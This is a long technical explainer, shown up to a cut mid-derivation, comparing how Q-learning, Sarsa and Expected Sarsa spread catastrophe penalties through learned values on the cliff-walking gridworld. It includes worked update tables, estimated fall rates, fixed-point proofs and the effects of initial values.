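# How Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa spread catastrophe penalties through learned values

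## What are values, penalties and backups?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. The agent tries actions without being told which are right, and over many attempts it shifts towards those that have brought more reward. Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa are three reinforcement learning methods whose update formulas differ in a single term. That term determines how far the penalty for a possible disaster spreads back to the situations before it, and so how much distance the agent learns to keep from a hazard.

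### Rewards, returns and penalties

At each time step the agent is in some state (a square on a board, say) and picks an action. The environment responds with a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent's rule for picking is its policy: for every state, a probability for each available action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the agent's goal as the largest total reward over the long run, which can mean accepting a poor reward now for better ones later. The total from time t onwards is the return:

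G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −100 that arrives ten steps from now adds about −39 to the current return. With γ = 1, it adds the full −100 no matter how far off it is. Setting γ = 1 is safe when the task is sure to end, as a game or a trip through a maze does. One complete run of such a task is called an episode.

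The return has a property on which all three methods rest. Today's return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}

A penalty is a negative reward. In the arithmetic, a catastrophe differs from a minor mishap only in the size of its penalty, so a designer who wants the agent to treat an event as a catastrophe has to assign it a large one. C denotes this catastrophe penalty.

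### The cliff grid

The usual example of a large penalty's effects is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns that Sutton and Barto use to compare Q-learning with Sarsa. The agent starts in the bottom left corner (S) and has to reach the bottom right corner (G). The ten cells between these corners are a cliff (x).

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  e  e  e  e  e  e  e  e  e  e  .
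S  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  G
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right. Every move gives a reward of −1, except a move into the cliff, which gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so after a fall it still has the whole walk ahead of it. Rewards are not discounted.

The ten cells marked e are the edge cells, where one step down is a fall. The shortest route goes one step up, eleven to the right and one down, passing through all ten edge cells. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. A route one row higher takes 15 steps, and one along the top row takes 17. Each extra row of distance from the cliff therefore adds only two steps, while a fall adds a penalty of 100 and at least 13 more steps to walk the route again.

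The board itself has no randomness. A move to the right always goes right, and the agent falls only through its own choice of action. From any cell, it can reach the goal without falling. The 100 is therefore an avoidable penalty, meaning that some available sequence of actions is certain to escape it.

### Q-values, and learning from the next estimate

To choose well, the agent needs to estimate what each action leads to. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and then continuing in a specified way. An action's value is therefore defined only once the agent's later behavior is specified. For example, in the edge cell five steps from the goal, moving right has a value of −5 if the agent then walks straight to the goal, and less if it takes a longer route or falls. Stepping down has a value of −113 if the agent takes the shortest route after its fall, and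 less if it does not.

The same goes for the value of a state, V(s), which summarises the Q-values of the actions available there. We can take the highest Q-value, assuming the agent will pick the best action, or average the Q-values, weighting each one by the probability that the agent picks that action.

The agent can get these estimates with Monte Carlo methods, which wait until an episode ends, add up the rewards that followed each action, and average the totals over many episodes. Temporal-difference methods, which include Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa, correct each estimate using the one that comes right after it, without waiting for the episode to end.

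Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, the driver expects to need another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a slow truck, the driver expects another 10. The trip from the highway exit ends up taking 23 minutes. A Monte Carlo method has to wait until the driver is home, then moves the estimate of 15 toward 23. A temporal-difference method can update while the driver is still behind the truck, moving the estimate toward 20, which is the 10 minutes just driven plus the 10 still expected. If each method moves its estimate halfway, the Monte Carlo estimate becomes 19 minutes and the temporal-difference estimate becomes 17.5.

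Such a correction is a backup, so named because it carries value information back from a later state to an earlier one. In symbols:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[target − Q(s, a)]

The target is the number towards which the backup moves the old estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap it closes. For a one-step method the target is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next state. (If the episode has ended, that value is zero.)

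When the agent steps off the cliff, the −100 penalty directly affects only one Q-value, that of stepping down from that edge cell. It can affect the Q-value of the move that led to the cell only through the cell's value, at a later backup, and it needs a further backup to reach the move before that. Whether the penalty spreads beyond the edge cell therefore depends on how the method turns the cell's four Q-values, one of them very low, into a single number.

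### Exploration

The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest current Q-value. An agent that always took it could settle into a mediocre habit early and never learn what the alternatives were worth. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, point out that purely greedy learning does not in general find the best behaviour, because finding it requires trying every action in every state repeatedly.

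The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the greedy action, and with probability ε it picks uniformly among all the actions, including the greedy one. With four actions, the greedy action has a total probability of 1 − ε + ε/4, and each of the other three has probability ε/4. At ε = 0.1, which Sutton and Barto use on the cliff grid, these probabilities are 92.5% and 2.5%.

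On an edge cell, one of the four actions, stepping down, is fatal. When stepping down is not the greedy action, the agent still does it through exploration with probability ε/4 on each move from that cell. This is the slip probability, p. Because the board is deterministic, an agent whose greedy actions avoid the cliff can fall only by exploring.

### Three rules that differ in one term

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The three methods then update Q(s, a) as follows.

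Sarsa:
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Expected Sarsa:
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning:
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The three updates differ only in the term that follows γ. In Sarsa, this term is the Q-value of a′, the action the agent has picked for its next move. In Expected Sarsa, it is the average of the Q-values of all actions b in s′, each weighted by the probability π(b|s′) that the policy picks it. In Q-learning, it is the highest of those Q-values, whatever the agent does next. Q-learning therefore makes a max backup, while Sarsa and Expected Sarsa make expectation backups. Expected Sarsa computes the average directly, and Sarsa samples it one action at a time.

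One update on the cliff grid shows the difference. In this example, the agent moves right from the edge cell six steps from the goal to the one five steps from it. Every estimate is already correct for an agent that takes the shortest path after its next move, so the old estimate for this move is −6. In the new cell, the Q-values are −5 for right, −7 for up, −7 for left and −113 for down. The reward is −1, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and ε is 0.1.

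For Q-learning, the new cell is worth −5, the best of the four. The target is −1 − 5 = −6, which equals the current estimate, so the estimate doesn't change.

For Expected Sarsa, the new cell is worth 0.925 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−7 − 7 − 113) = −7.8. The target is −8.8, and the estimate moves halfway to it, to −7.4.

For Sarsa the result depends on which action the agent happens to pick next.

| Method | Value used for the new cell | Target | New estimate |
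|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −5 | −6 | −6 |
| Expected Sarsa | −7.8 | −8.8 | −7.4 |
| Sarsa, next action right (92.5%) | −5 | −6 | −6 |
| Sarsa, next action up or left (5%) | −7 | −8 | −7 |
| Sarsa, next action down (2.5%) | −113 | −114 | −60 |

Sarsa's update is usually identical to Q-learning's, but one time in forty it is very large. Picking "down" is enough to trigger the large update, before any fall, because the estimate for that action is already −113. Weighted by their probabilities, the three possible Sarsa results average −7.4, the same as the Expected Sarsa result.

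The new cell is worth 2.8 less under the average than under the maximum, and the fatal action accounts for 2.7 of that. This action has a 2.5% chance of happening and the agent could avoid it, but it still makes the approach to it look worse. Under the maximum, the same −113 is in the table of estimates but has no effect on the previous cell.

These are the results of a single backup. The Q-values in the new cell also change during learning, and the updates continue until they cancel out on average. A set of values that a rule leaves unchanged on average is a fixed point of that rule, and learning converges to it under standard conditions. The −6 in the example was already at the fixed point of Q-learning but not of either form of Sarsa, and the values that the two forms of Sarsa settle on lead to a different route across the board.

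### On-policy and off-policy

An on-policy method, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the behaviour the agent is following, including its exploration. An off-policy method, such as Q-learning, learns the value of some other behaviour from the same experience. In Q-learning the agent explores, but the values describe an agent that never explores again after the action being valued. Exploration still affects which states and actions Q-learning updates, but not the values those updates are meant to approximate.

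Singh and colleagues motivate on-policy learning with the example of a robot in a dangerous place. The robot must keep exploring, and some of its exploration will end badly. An on-policy learner takes those bad outcomes into account, so it tends to avoid places where exploring is risky. They also give a three-state example, with γ = 0.9, in which the best action depends on how much the agent explores. In one state, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9 if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, it too often takes a harmful action in the state that follows the first action. The values then drop to 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action becomes better. Both pairs of values are correct, but they assume different behaviour after the first step.

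Expected Sarsa is on-policy if it averages over the probabilities with which the agent acts, and off-policy if it averages over a different policy. Unless otherwise specified, the name refers to the on-policy version. If the average uses the greedy policy, which puts all the weight on the best action, the formula becomes Q-learning, as Sutton and Barto note. The three rules differ only in how they treat exploratory actions, so they coincide if the agent stops exploring.

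### Where the rules come from

Watkins (1989) introduced Q-learning in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and sketched a proof that it converges. In a recollection on Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* page, Watkins traces the idea to a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a way of calculating the best policy when the environment's rules are fully known. Watkins also traces it to the question of what an agent could learn from inside such an environment without knowing the rules.

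Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced Sarsa as Modified Connectionist Q-Learning, in a report on training neural networks to steer a simulated robot around obstacles. Sutton renamed it in 1996 after the five quantities its update uses: s, a, r, s′, a′. John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, proposed the averaged form, now called Expected Sarsa, as an improvement on Q-learning. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), unaware of John's paper, worked out the method's properties in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* and proved that it converges under the same conditions as Sarsa.

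## What do Q-learning and Sarsa learn on the cliff grid?

Sutton and Barto compared Q-learning and Sarsa on the cliff grid in Example 6.6 of their textbook. Both agents explored with a constant ε of 0.1, and the graph covers 500 episodes. Teachers commonly use the example to introduce on-policy and off-policy learning, and researchers still test new methods on the grid. *QnRL* (2026), a paper on quantum reinforcement learning, uses it partly because a fall carries a large penalty and sends the agent back to the start.

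### The routes and the learning curves

Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, along the edge cells. Sarsa learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. In the graph, each agent's total reward per episode rises quickly at first and then levels off, at roughly −25 for Sarsa and roughly −50 for Q-learning.

Q-learning found the better route but earned less reward than Sarsa. Its agent walks beside the cliff while still making exploratory moves, and some of those moves take it over the edge. The falls don't drive it to another route, because Q-learning updates its values with the maximum over next actions, which leaves out the penalty for falling. Sarsa includes that penalty in its values, so the longer route has a higher value.

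### How often does Q-learning fall?

Sutton and Barto do not derive the level of −50, but the grid's rules are simple enough to check it by hand. The figures below are rough, unpublished estimates.

Suppose Q-learning has finished learning, and its agent follows the shortest route except when it explores. On each edge cell it steps down with slip probability p = ε/4 = 0.025. It gets past one such cell safely with probability 0.975, and past all ten with probability

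0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.776

About 22% of crossings therefore end in a fall. After a fall the agent starts again within the same episode and faces the same odds, so the average number of falls per completed episode is

(1 − 0.776) / 0.776 ≈ 0.29

The start is an eleventh risky cell because the cliff begins directly to its right. An agent that explores by moving right on its first step falls immediately. *Agent2World* (2025), a paper on generating such environments automatically, gives this move as its example of a fall in a specification of the grid. With eleven risky cells, the chance of a safe crossing drops to 0.757, and the average rises to 0.32 falls per episode.

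The return then has three parts:

| Source of the cost | Points per episode |
|---|---|
| Falls: 0.29 to 0.32, at 100 each | 29 to 32 |
| The successful crossing: 13 steps, plus one or two lost to harmless exploratory moves | about 14.5 |
| Steps walked before a fall: about 6 for each | about 2 |

These add up to a return between −45 and −50, close to the level of the Q-learning curve. The estimate leaves out some details that shift the total by a few points in either direction. For example, a step backwards takes the agent over the same edge cell twice, while a step up may let it bypass several edge cells.

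The same method gives an estimate of Sarsa's return. A route along the top row takes 17 steps, and exploration adds about two. Every route risks a fall at the start, which lowers the return by nearly 3 points per episode on average. The estimated return is therefore about −22, a little better than the −25 on the graph. Over 500 episodes, the two estimates imply about 150 falls for an agent that walks the edge and about 15 for one that keeps to the top row, not counting the extra falls early in learning.

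The average return is a poor guide to a typical episode. In about three out of four episodes, the agent on the edge doesn't fall and earns around −14 or −15, which is better than the roughly −19 that the top-row agent earns when it doesn't fall. But one fall subtracts about seven times as much reward as the whole walk, which is enough to make the edge route much worse on average.

The curves are noisy because they depend heavily on a few falls. Captions from earlier versions of the figure, reprinted in McGill University's *Lecture 10* (2026), describe a single run, smoothed by averaging ten successive episodes. At the fall rate estimated above, a ten-episode average for Q-learning would typically vary by about 20 points by chance, nearly as much as the gap between the two curves.

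Better evidence comes from van Seijen and colleagues, whose experiment on the same grid also appears in the McGill University lecture. They averaged returns over 50,000 runs of 100 episodes and over 10 runs of 100,000 episodes. Expected Sarsa, which like Sarsa takes exploration into account, earned more than Q-learning at every step size. In the long runs, Q-learning had the same average return at every step size, so they concluded that Q-learning had converged long before the end. Chance therefore does not explain the gap, and more training would not close it.

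### Training reward and greedy-route reward

Which method does better on this grid depends on whether we measure training reward or greedy-route reward. Training reward is what the agent collects while exploring. Greedy-route reward is what it would collect if it stopped exploring and took the greedy action in every cell. Researchers also call these online and offline performance. In slides for a University of Alberta course, Machado lists the choice between them among the questions to settle before picking an algorithm.

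On the cliff grid, the greedy-route reward needs no experiment. Without exploration neither agent falls, so the return is minus the number of steps.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, ε = 0.1 | about −50 | about −25 |
| Greedy-route reward | −13 | −15 or −17 |

While the agents explore, Sarsa scores about 25 points more per episode than Q-learning. Once they stop exploring, Q-learning scores 2 points more than Sarsa if Sarsa's route runs one row above the edge cells, or 4 more if it runs along the top row.

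The two measures can move in opposite directions during a single run. According to van Seijen and colleagues, Q-learning first finds a detour some way from the cliff, then shortens it step by step until it runs along the edge. Each improvement raises the greedy-route reward but exposes the exploring agent to more falls. Over the first 100 episodes, a step size somewhat below the maximum, α = 1, earned more than the maximum did, although one would expect α = 1 to work best because Q-learning's updates have no randomness on this grid. They explain that the agent apparently took longer to reach the edge with the smaller step size.

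*Temporal Second Difference Traces* (2011) reports both training reward and the quality of the learned policies on a different cliff grid, where the reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −20 for falling, and ε stays at 0.3. No agent in its plot of training reward behaves optimally, because they all keep exploring. But the policies Q-learning learned were optimal in every case, across 30 policies for each of 49 initial conditions.

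The greedy route's return is easy to confuse with the reward earned during training. Zhong (2024), in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, describes Q-learning's reward curve as converging to a high value, which fits the greedy route. A page later, Zhong explains why Q-learning's reward is lower than Sarsa's, which fits the training reward. Imperial College London's *Comparing Model-Free RL Algorithms*, an interactive teaching page about a balancing task, avoids this confusion by showing the average training return and the greedy policy's average return separately.

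Which number matters depends on what the agent does after training. Jensen points out in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) that people often train a Q-learning agent with exploration and then evaluate it without any, or lower ε to zero during training. Sutton and Barto note that Sarsa also converges to the shortest route if ε shrinks gradually. More exactly, this requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often while its policy approaches the greedy one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

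The blog tutorial *Part 4* lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over 2,000 episodes of Q-learning. Early rewards were poor because the agent acted almost at random, but Q-learning eventually overtook Sarsa. This is consistent with the hand calculation, in which the slip probability at ε = 0.01 is only 0.0025, so an agent on the edge falls about once in 35 episodes and earns around −16 on average.

### How far from the cliff does Sarsa walk?

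In reproductions of the experiment, Q-learning consistently follows the cliff edge and Sarsa keeps away from it. *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, finds the same two routes and the same ranking by training reward. The reproductions differ in how far Sarsa's route is from the edge.

Weatherwax's program *learn_cw* (2007) runs the textbook's version of the task with ε = 0.1 and no discounting. Weatherwax reports that after 10,000 episodes, Sarsa's route followed the top row, as far from the cliff as the grid allows. *Part 4* also reports a top-row route with ε = 0.1. But Zhihan (2020), in *SARSA vs. Q-Learning*, found a Sarsa route only one row above the cells bordering the cliff, two steps longer than the shortest route.

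Part of the difference may come from the task. Zhihan's grid has 5 rows and 15 columns, and an agent that steps into a trap loses 100 points but continues from there instead of returning to the start, so a fall lowers the total reward less than on the standard grid. Another likely cause is noise in Sarsa's sampled updates, which grows with the step size. Sutton and Barto's description of Example 6.6 gives no step size, so a reproduction can match everything they specify and still use a different one.

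Reported training rewards also vary. *Part 4* reports −25 for Sarsa, in line with the textbook, but −75 for Q-learning. An agent walking the edge would need to fall nearly 0.6 times per episode to score −75, about twice the estimate above. The chart also shows the same value for Q-learning at every point after the first, which is unlikely for real training rewards. The tutorial supports the ranking of the two methods, but the size of the gap it reports is doubtful.

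Zhihan also found that Q-learning's best episodes were optimal and Sarsa's were not, although Sarsa's smoothed reward was higher most of the time. This is expected if an agent on the edge does well whenever it avoids a fall. On the standard grid at ε = 0.1, such an agent would walk the optimal 13-step route in about 36% of episodes (0.925¹³).

Sarsa's reward in Zhihan's runs occasionally dropped sharply. Its agent entered the traps so rarely that it had learned little about getting out of them. Even after 10,000 episodes, the greedy action in three of the traps led into another trap. Q-learning's agent fell in far more often and had learned to step straight out. Weatherwax saw a similar gap in Q-learning's policy, which looked strange in parts of the grid, but this did little harm because the agent seldom went there.

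Q-learning and Sarsa also learn different routes under other rewards and exploration rates. In Jensen's version of the task, reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, and falling gives −100 and ends the episode. With ε = 0.3, Q-learning learned to move right directly above the cliff, while Sarsa learned to keep a safe distance. The slip probability at that ε is 0.075, so on the standard grid an agent would get past all ten edge cells only 46% of the time.

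Jensen also trained Q-learning with ε at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, running ten simulations for each value. The more the agent explored, the less reward it received during training, and the agent that never explored reached the optimal policy. The agent could do without exploration because the grid has only one rewarding state, so there was no lesser goal to settle for. On a second grid, with goals worth 20 and 50, some exploration could help the agent find the larger reward.

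## Why does the maximum keep an avoidable penalty out of earlier values?

By the estimate above, a Q-learning agent on the cliff grid falls about once every three episodes and loses 100 points each time, yet it still walks along the edge. Tracing a single fall through the updates shows which learned values the penalty changes.

### One fall, update by update

In an example with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, nearly every Q-value on the board has settled late in training. The exception is "down" in the edge cell five steps from the goal. The agent has tried it only once, and that fall moved the estimate halfway from 0 to −113, to −56.5.

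Now an exploratory move takes the agent over the edge again. It returns to the start, goes up one cell and walks right. On its eighth move after the fall, it reaches the cell it fell from again.

| Move | Reward | Best Q-value in the new cell | Target | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, off the cliff | −100 | −13 | −113 | −56.5 | −84.75 |
| Up from the start | −1 | −12 | −13 | −13 | −13 |
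| Right, back into the cell of the fall | −1 | −5 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The six moves between the last two rows change nothing either. Only the update in the last row could have passed the penalty on. The cell's estimate for moving down is now −84.75, but the backup uses only the highest of the cell's four estimates, which is −5 for moving right. More falls from the same cell would lower the estimate for "down" to −98.9, then −105.9, and on towards −113, but every backup into the cell would still use −5, including when the agent enters from above or from the right.

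*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) describes the maximum as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from the new state. Singh and colleagues describe the actions that the maximum compares as hypothetical, because the agent may not take the one with the highest value.

### Where the values settle

At the fixed point of Q-learning, every entry in the table satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. For a deterministic world it reads:

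Q(s, a) = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)

For an edge cell d steps from the goal, where d runs from 2 to 11, the solution is:

| Action | Q-value |
|---|---|
| Right | −d |
| Up or left | −(d + 2) |
| Down | −100 − 13 = −113 |

The 13 accounts for the walk from the start after the fall. The edge cell's value is the maximum, −d, where d is its remaining distance to the goal. The cell directly above it is worth −(d + 1), so the edge cell is one point better.

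Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning reaches these values with probability 1 from any starting values, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and a table stores a separate Q-value for each state and action. Their main theorem covers discounted tasks, and they also sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks in which the agent eventually reaches a final state whatever it does. The cliff grid doesn't quite fit that description, because an agent could pace back and forth forever. But it would lose a point per step, so its return would fall without limit. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) use this condition in *ROSARL* to guarantee a best policy in undiscounted tasks.

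### Making the penalty a thousand times larger

Suppose that in a deterministic world some actions, called fatal, trigger the penalty C, and that every state has a non-fatal action at least as good as any fatal one. Then raising the penalty from C to a larger C′ lowers each fatal action's Q-value by exactly C′ − C and leaves every other Q-value unchanged.

We can prove this by subtracting C′ − C from the fatal entries of the old fixed point and checking that the new table satisfies the Bellman equation.

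For a harmless action, the reward is the same as before. The highest Q-value in the next state is also the same, because a harmless action has that value and lowering the other actions' Q-values can't change the maximum. The equation therefore still holds.

For a fatal action, the reward is lower by C′ − C and the value of the next state hasn't changed. The right-hand side therefore drops by the amount subtracted from the entry, so the equation holds here too.

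The new table is the only fixed point. For γ below 1, the McGill University slides *Sequential decision making* give the standard argument. A full round of max backups shrinks the largest difference between any two tables by at least a factor of γ, so two different tables can't both stay unchanged. On the cliff grid, where γ = 1, the fixed point is unique because every step loses points. In any table that satisfies the equation, each greedy move leads to a state worth at least one point more than the last. That can't continue forever on a finite board, so the greedy path must reach the goal, and the table's values are the returns of real routes. The equation also rules out any better route, so these values must be the best possible returns.

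The agent can act in 37 cells of the cliff grid, with four actions in each, so there are 148 Q-values. Eleven of these are for moves that go over the cliff, which are "down" in the ten edge cells and "right" at the start. If the penalty for a fall is 100,000 instead of 100, those eleven values settle at −100,013 and the other 137 settle at the same values as before.

### How large must the penalty be for this to hold?

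The proof holds only if the fatal action is not the best one available. On the standard grid, any positive penalty meets this condition, because a fall also sends the agent back to the start. Even if the penalty for falling were 1 point, the same as for an ordinary step, the other 137 values would be no different from those with a penalty of 100.

This would change if a fall ended the episode and reaching the goal earned no reward, because falling would then save the agent the rest of the walk. Walking from the start to the goal gives a return of −13, so with a penalty of 5 the best policy would be to step straight off the cliff. The penalty C would have to exceed 13 to prevent this. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a similar four-state example, where the unsafe state is closer than the goal and both end the episode. With a penalty of 1 the best policy leads to the unsafe state, and with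 a penalty above 2 it leads to the goal.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for deterministic systems with discounting. It considers the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. If failure always follows within a bounded time after the system leaves that set, a penalty above some finite threshold does not affect any value inside the set. Those values equal the ones the agent would have if failure were forbidden. On the cliff grid, this means Q-learning gives the harmless actions the values they would have if a fence ran along the edge.

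The threshold can be high when the penalty arrives late. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end, before it breaks on the ground. By their formula, with the settings they plot, the threshold is about 4.4 for a fall lasting one time unit and about 39 for a fall lasting three. It rises because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives only when the robot hits the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) similarly compares the worst return from staying safe forever with what an agent can collect before a disaster it can no longer avoid.

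Even when an avoidable penalty doesn't change where earlier values settle, its size can affect how long they take to get there. In a small grid with a lava cell, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that Q-learning took longer to converge with larger penalties. Their grid replaces a quarter of the agent's moves with random ones, so falling into the lava is partly a matter of chance, which is one reason a penalty can affect earlier values despite the maximum. Massiani and colleagues also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration in practice, although it does no harm in theory.

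### What the values leave out

The cliff penalty appears in the Q-value of the fatal action. In every edge cell, "down" has the lowest Q-value by at least 100 points, so a greedy agent never takes it. The penalty doesn't lower the value of the edge cell itself, because that value is calculated as if every later choice will be the best one. An agent that always chooses this way is exactly as safe on the edge as in the top row.

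Jensen shows how much this assumption matters by computing state values for two fixed policies on the same cliff grid, with the same penalty. When the agent moves at random, cells near the cliff have low values even close to the goal, because the agent often falls from them. When it behaves optimally, every cell has a high value, and cells closer to the goal have slightly higher values. Q-learning approaches the values for optimal behavior.

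Raising the penalty therefore doesn't prevent falls once learning has settled. If a designer raises it from 100 to 100,000, the greedy route still runs along the edge and the slip probability is still ε/4, so the agent falls as often as before. At about 0.3 falls per episode, the average training return drops from roughly −50 to roughly −30,000.

### Starting from zero

Early in training, the highest Q-value in a cell may belong to an action the agent has never tried. Watkins and Dayan caution that these early Q-values may not match the policy they imply. Whether the maximum keeps the penalty out of earlier values then depends on the initial values, which the programmer chooses.

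Action values are commonly initialized to zero. This is optimistic on the cliff grid, where every reward is negative and so every true value is below zero. Suppose the agent's first action in an edge cell is to step down. With α = 0.5, the estimate for "down" drops to about −50. The estimates for the other three actions are still 0, so the maximum is 0, and the next backup that uses this cell's value does not include the penalty for the fall.

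As the agent tries the other actions, their estimates fall too, but never below their true values. If every entry in the table is at or above its true value, then so is every target, because a target is the true reward plus a maximum that is no lower than the true one. Moving an estimate part of the way to such a target can't take it below its true value. An edge cell d steps from the goal therefore has a value between −d and 0 throughout training, and the penalty never spreads beyond the fatal entries.

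Optimistic initial values also cause some falls. When "right" has dropped to −3 in an edge cell and "down" is still untried at 0, the greedy action is to step off the cliff. An agent that keeps returning to an edge cell will do this at least once, even with ε = 0. With α = 0.5, one fall is enough to make "down" look worse than "right". With α = 0.01, each fall lowers the estimate for "down" by only about a point, so in the cell five steps from the goal it can take about five falls.

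These falls may also explain the detours that van Seijen and colleagues saw early in Q-learning's training. If their agents' values started at zero, a spreading penalty can't have caused the detours. The values in the upper rows probably settled first, because trying out an edge cell involves a fall and a return to the start.

### Starting from very low values

If the initial values are low enough, the penalty does spread to earlier values for a while. Suppose every Q-value starts at −200 and α = 1, so that each backup replaces the old estimate. The agent has learned a route through the second row from the top, which gives the start a value of −15, but it has tried no actions in the edge cells. An exploratory move then takes it down into the edge cell five steps from the goal, and it falls from there.

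The target for "down" is −100 − 15 = −115. This is higher than the −200 estimate for each of the three untried actions, so the fatal action now has the best estimate in the cell, and the cell's value is −115. If the agent later moves right into this cell from the previous edge cell, that move gets a value of −116. If no other action in the previous cell has a better estimate, the move into it from the cell before gets −117, and the penalty spreads along the edge through harmless moves.

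The error stops spreading when the agent tries "up" in the cell it fell from. The cell above has a value of −6, so "up" gets −7 and becomes the maximum. The next backup into the cell uses −7 instead of −115. The correction moves back along the edge one backup at a time, as the error did.

For the maximum to pass the penalty back, the fall must have a higher value than the untried actions, so their initial values must be below −100 plus the current value of the start. Once the start has reached its final value of −13, the limit is −113. Initial values of −200 are low enough then, but not while the start is also still at −200. In that case the target for the fall is −300, and the untried actions hide the penalty just as they do when everything starts at zero.

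Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, study initial values as a way to speed up tasks where the agent has to reach a goal in minimal time, and note that no precise rules exist for choosing them. Wiewiora proved that raising or lowering all the initial Q-values in a state by the same amount has the same effect on learning as a kind of bonus reward called potential-based shaping. Such bonuses do not change which policy is best, so giving the edge cells low initial values makes the agent avoid them at first but does not change the fixed point.

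That first phase can still be long, and the agent can incur many penalties during it. In the example above, with ε = 0.1, the agent tries "up" on only one in 40 of its visits to the cell. On about 37 of the other 39, it takes the action with the highest estimated value, which is to step off the cliff.

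## Where does the penalty go when the backup averages over actions?

An expectation backup gives some weight to every action in the next cell, including the fatal one. The penalty for a single fall therefore lowers the value of the edge cell, and then the values of the cells that lead to it.

### One fall, crossing by crossing

The penalty is easiest to trace if a fall ends the episode, as it does in Jensen's version of the grid. We can also leave out the rewards for ordinary steps. A return is a sum of rewards, so for a fixed behaviour each value is the sum of a part due to ordinary steps and a part due to the penalty. The table below shows only the penalty part.

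Suppose the agent walks along the edge with ε = 0.1. In each edge cell it moves right with a fixed probability of 0.925 and in each of the other three directions with a fixed probability of 0.025. Every penalty part starts at zero, and γ and the step size α are both 1. Expected Sarsa can use this step size on a deterministic board because its updates there have no variance, as van Seijen and colleagues point out. The agent falls from the edge cell five steps from the goal on its first crossing, then crosses safely three times.

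| Crossing | Move | Penalty part of the move's Q-value | Penalty part of the value of the cell it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down, from 5 steps away | −100 | −2.5 |
| 2 | Right, from 6 to 5 steps away | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| 3 | Right, from 7 to 6 steps away | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| 4 | Right, from 8 to 7 steps away | −2.1 | −2.0 |

After the fall, the edge cell's value includes 0.025 × (−100) = −2.5. On the second crossing, the −2.5 enters the value of the move into that cell. The agent made the preceding move while the next cell's value was still zero, so the penalty doesn't reach that move until the third crossing. The penalty moves back one cell per crossing. With a max backup, every entry below the −100 and the whole last column would be zero. Sarsa produces the same numbers on average.

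The penalty part shrinks by 7.5% from one cell to the next because the other three actions in each cell still have estimates of zero. Most of this loss is temporary. Moving left only takes the agent back along the same route, so once the agent has tried it, the estimate for that move also includes the danger ahead. Stepping down from any of these cells is a fall and adds another −100. Only moving up can take the agent around the danger.

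*EigenSafe* (2025), a framework for estimating how safe a controlled system is, describes the same growth in terms of the probability of staying safe. In this framework, the probability of staying safe for t + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of staying safe for t steps. If all Q-values start at zero and each round of expectation backups updates every Q-value once, then after k rounds the penalty part of a cell's value is −100 times the chance of falling within the next k moves.

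### The falling-probability formula

As the number of rounds grows, the limit of k moves disappears. For a fall that ends the episode, the penalty part of the value settles at

penalty part of V(s) = −C × F(s)

Here F(s) is the discounted probability that the evaluated behaviour falls when it starts from s:

F(s) = P(fall on move 1) + γ P(fall on move 2) + γ² P(fall on move 3) + …

The evaluated behaviour is the policy whose probabilities the backup uses, which here is the agent's own ε-greedy policy.

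The formula follows from the definition of the return. An episode contains at most one fall. A fall on move k adds −Cγ^(k−1) to the return from s, and without a fall, the penalty adds nothing. Averaging over all possible episodes gives −C × F(s). Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove the undiscounted case this way, assigning a cost of 1 to every episode that ends in an error state and 0 to every other episode, so the average cost equals the probability of an error.

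The expectation backup reaches the same number without looking at whole episodes. An agent in s either falls on its next move or survives it and faces the falling probability of the next state:

F(s) = P(fatal action in s) + γ Σ_b π(b|s) F(s′_b)

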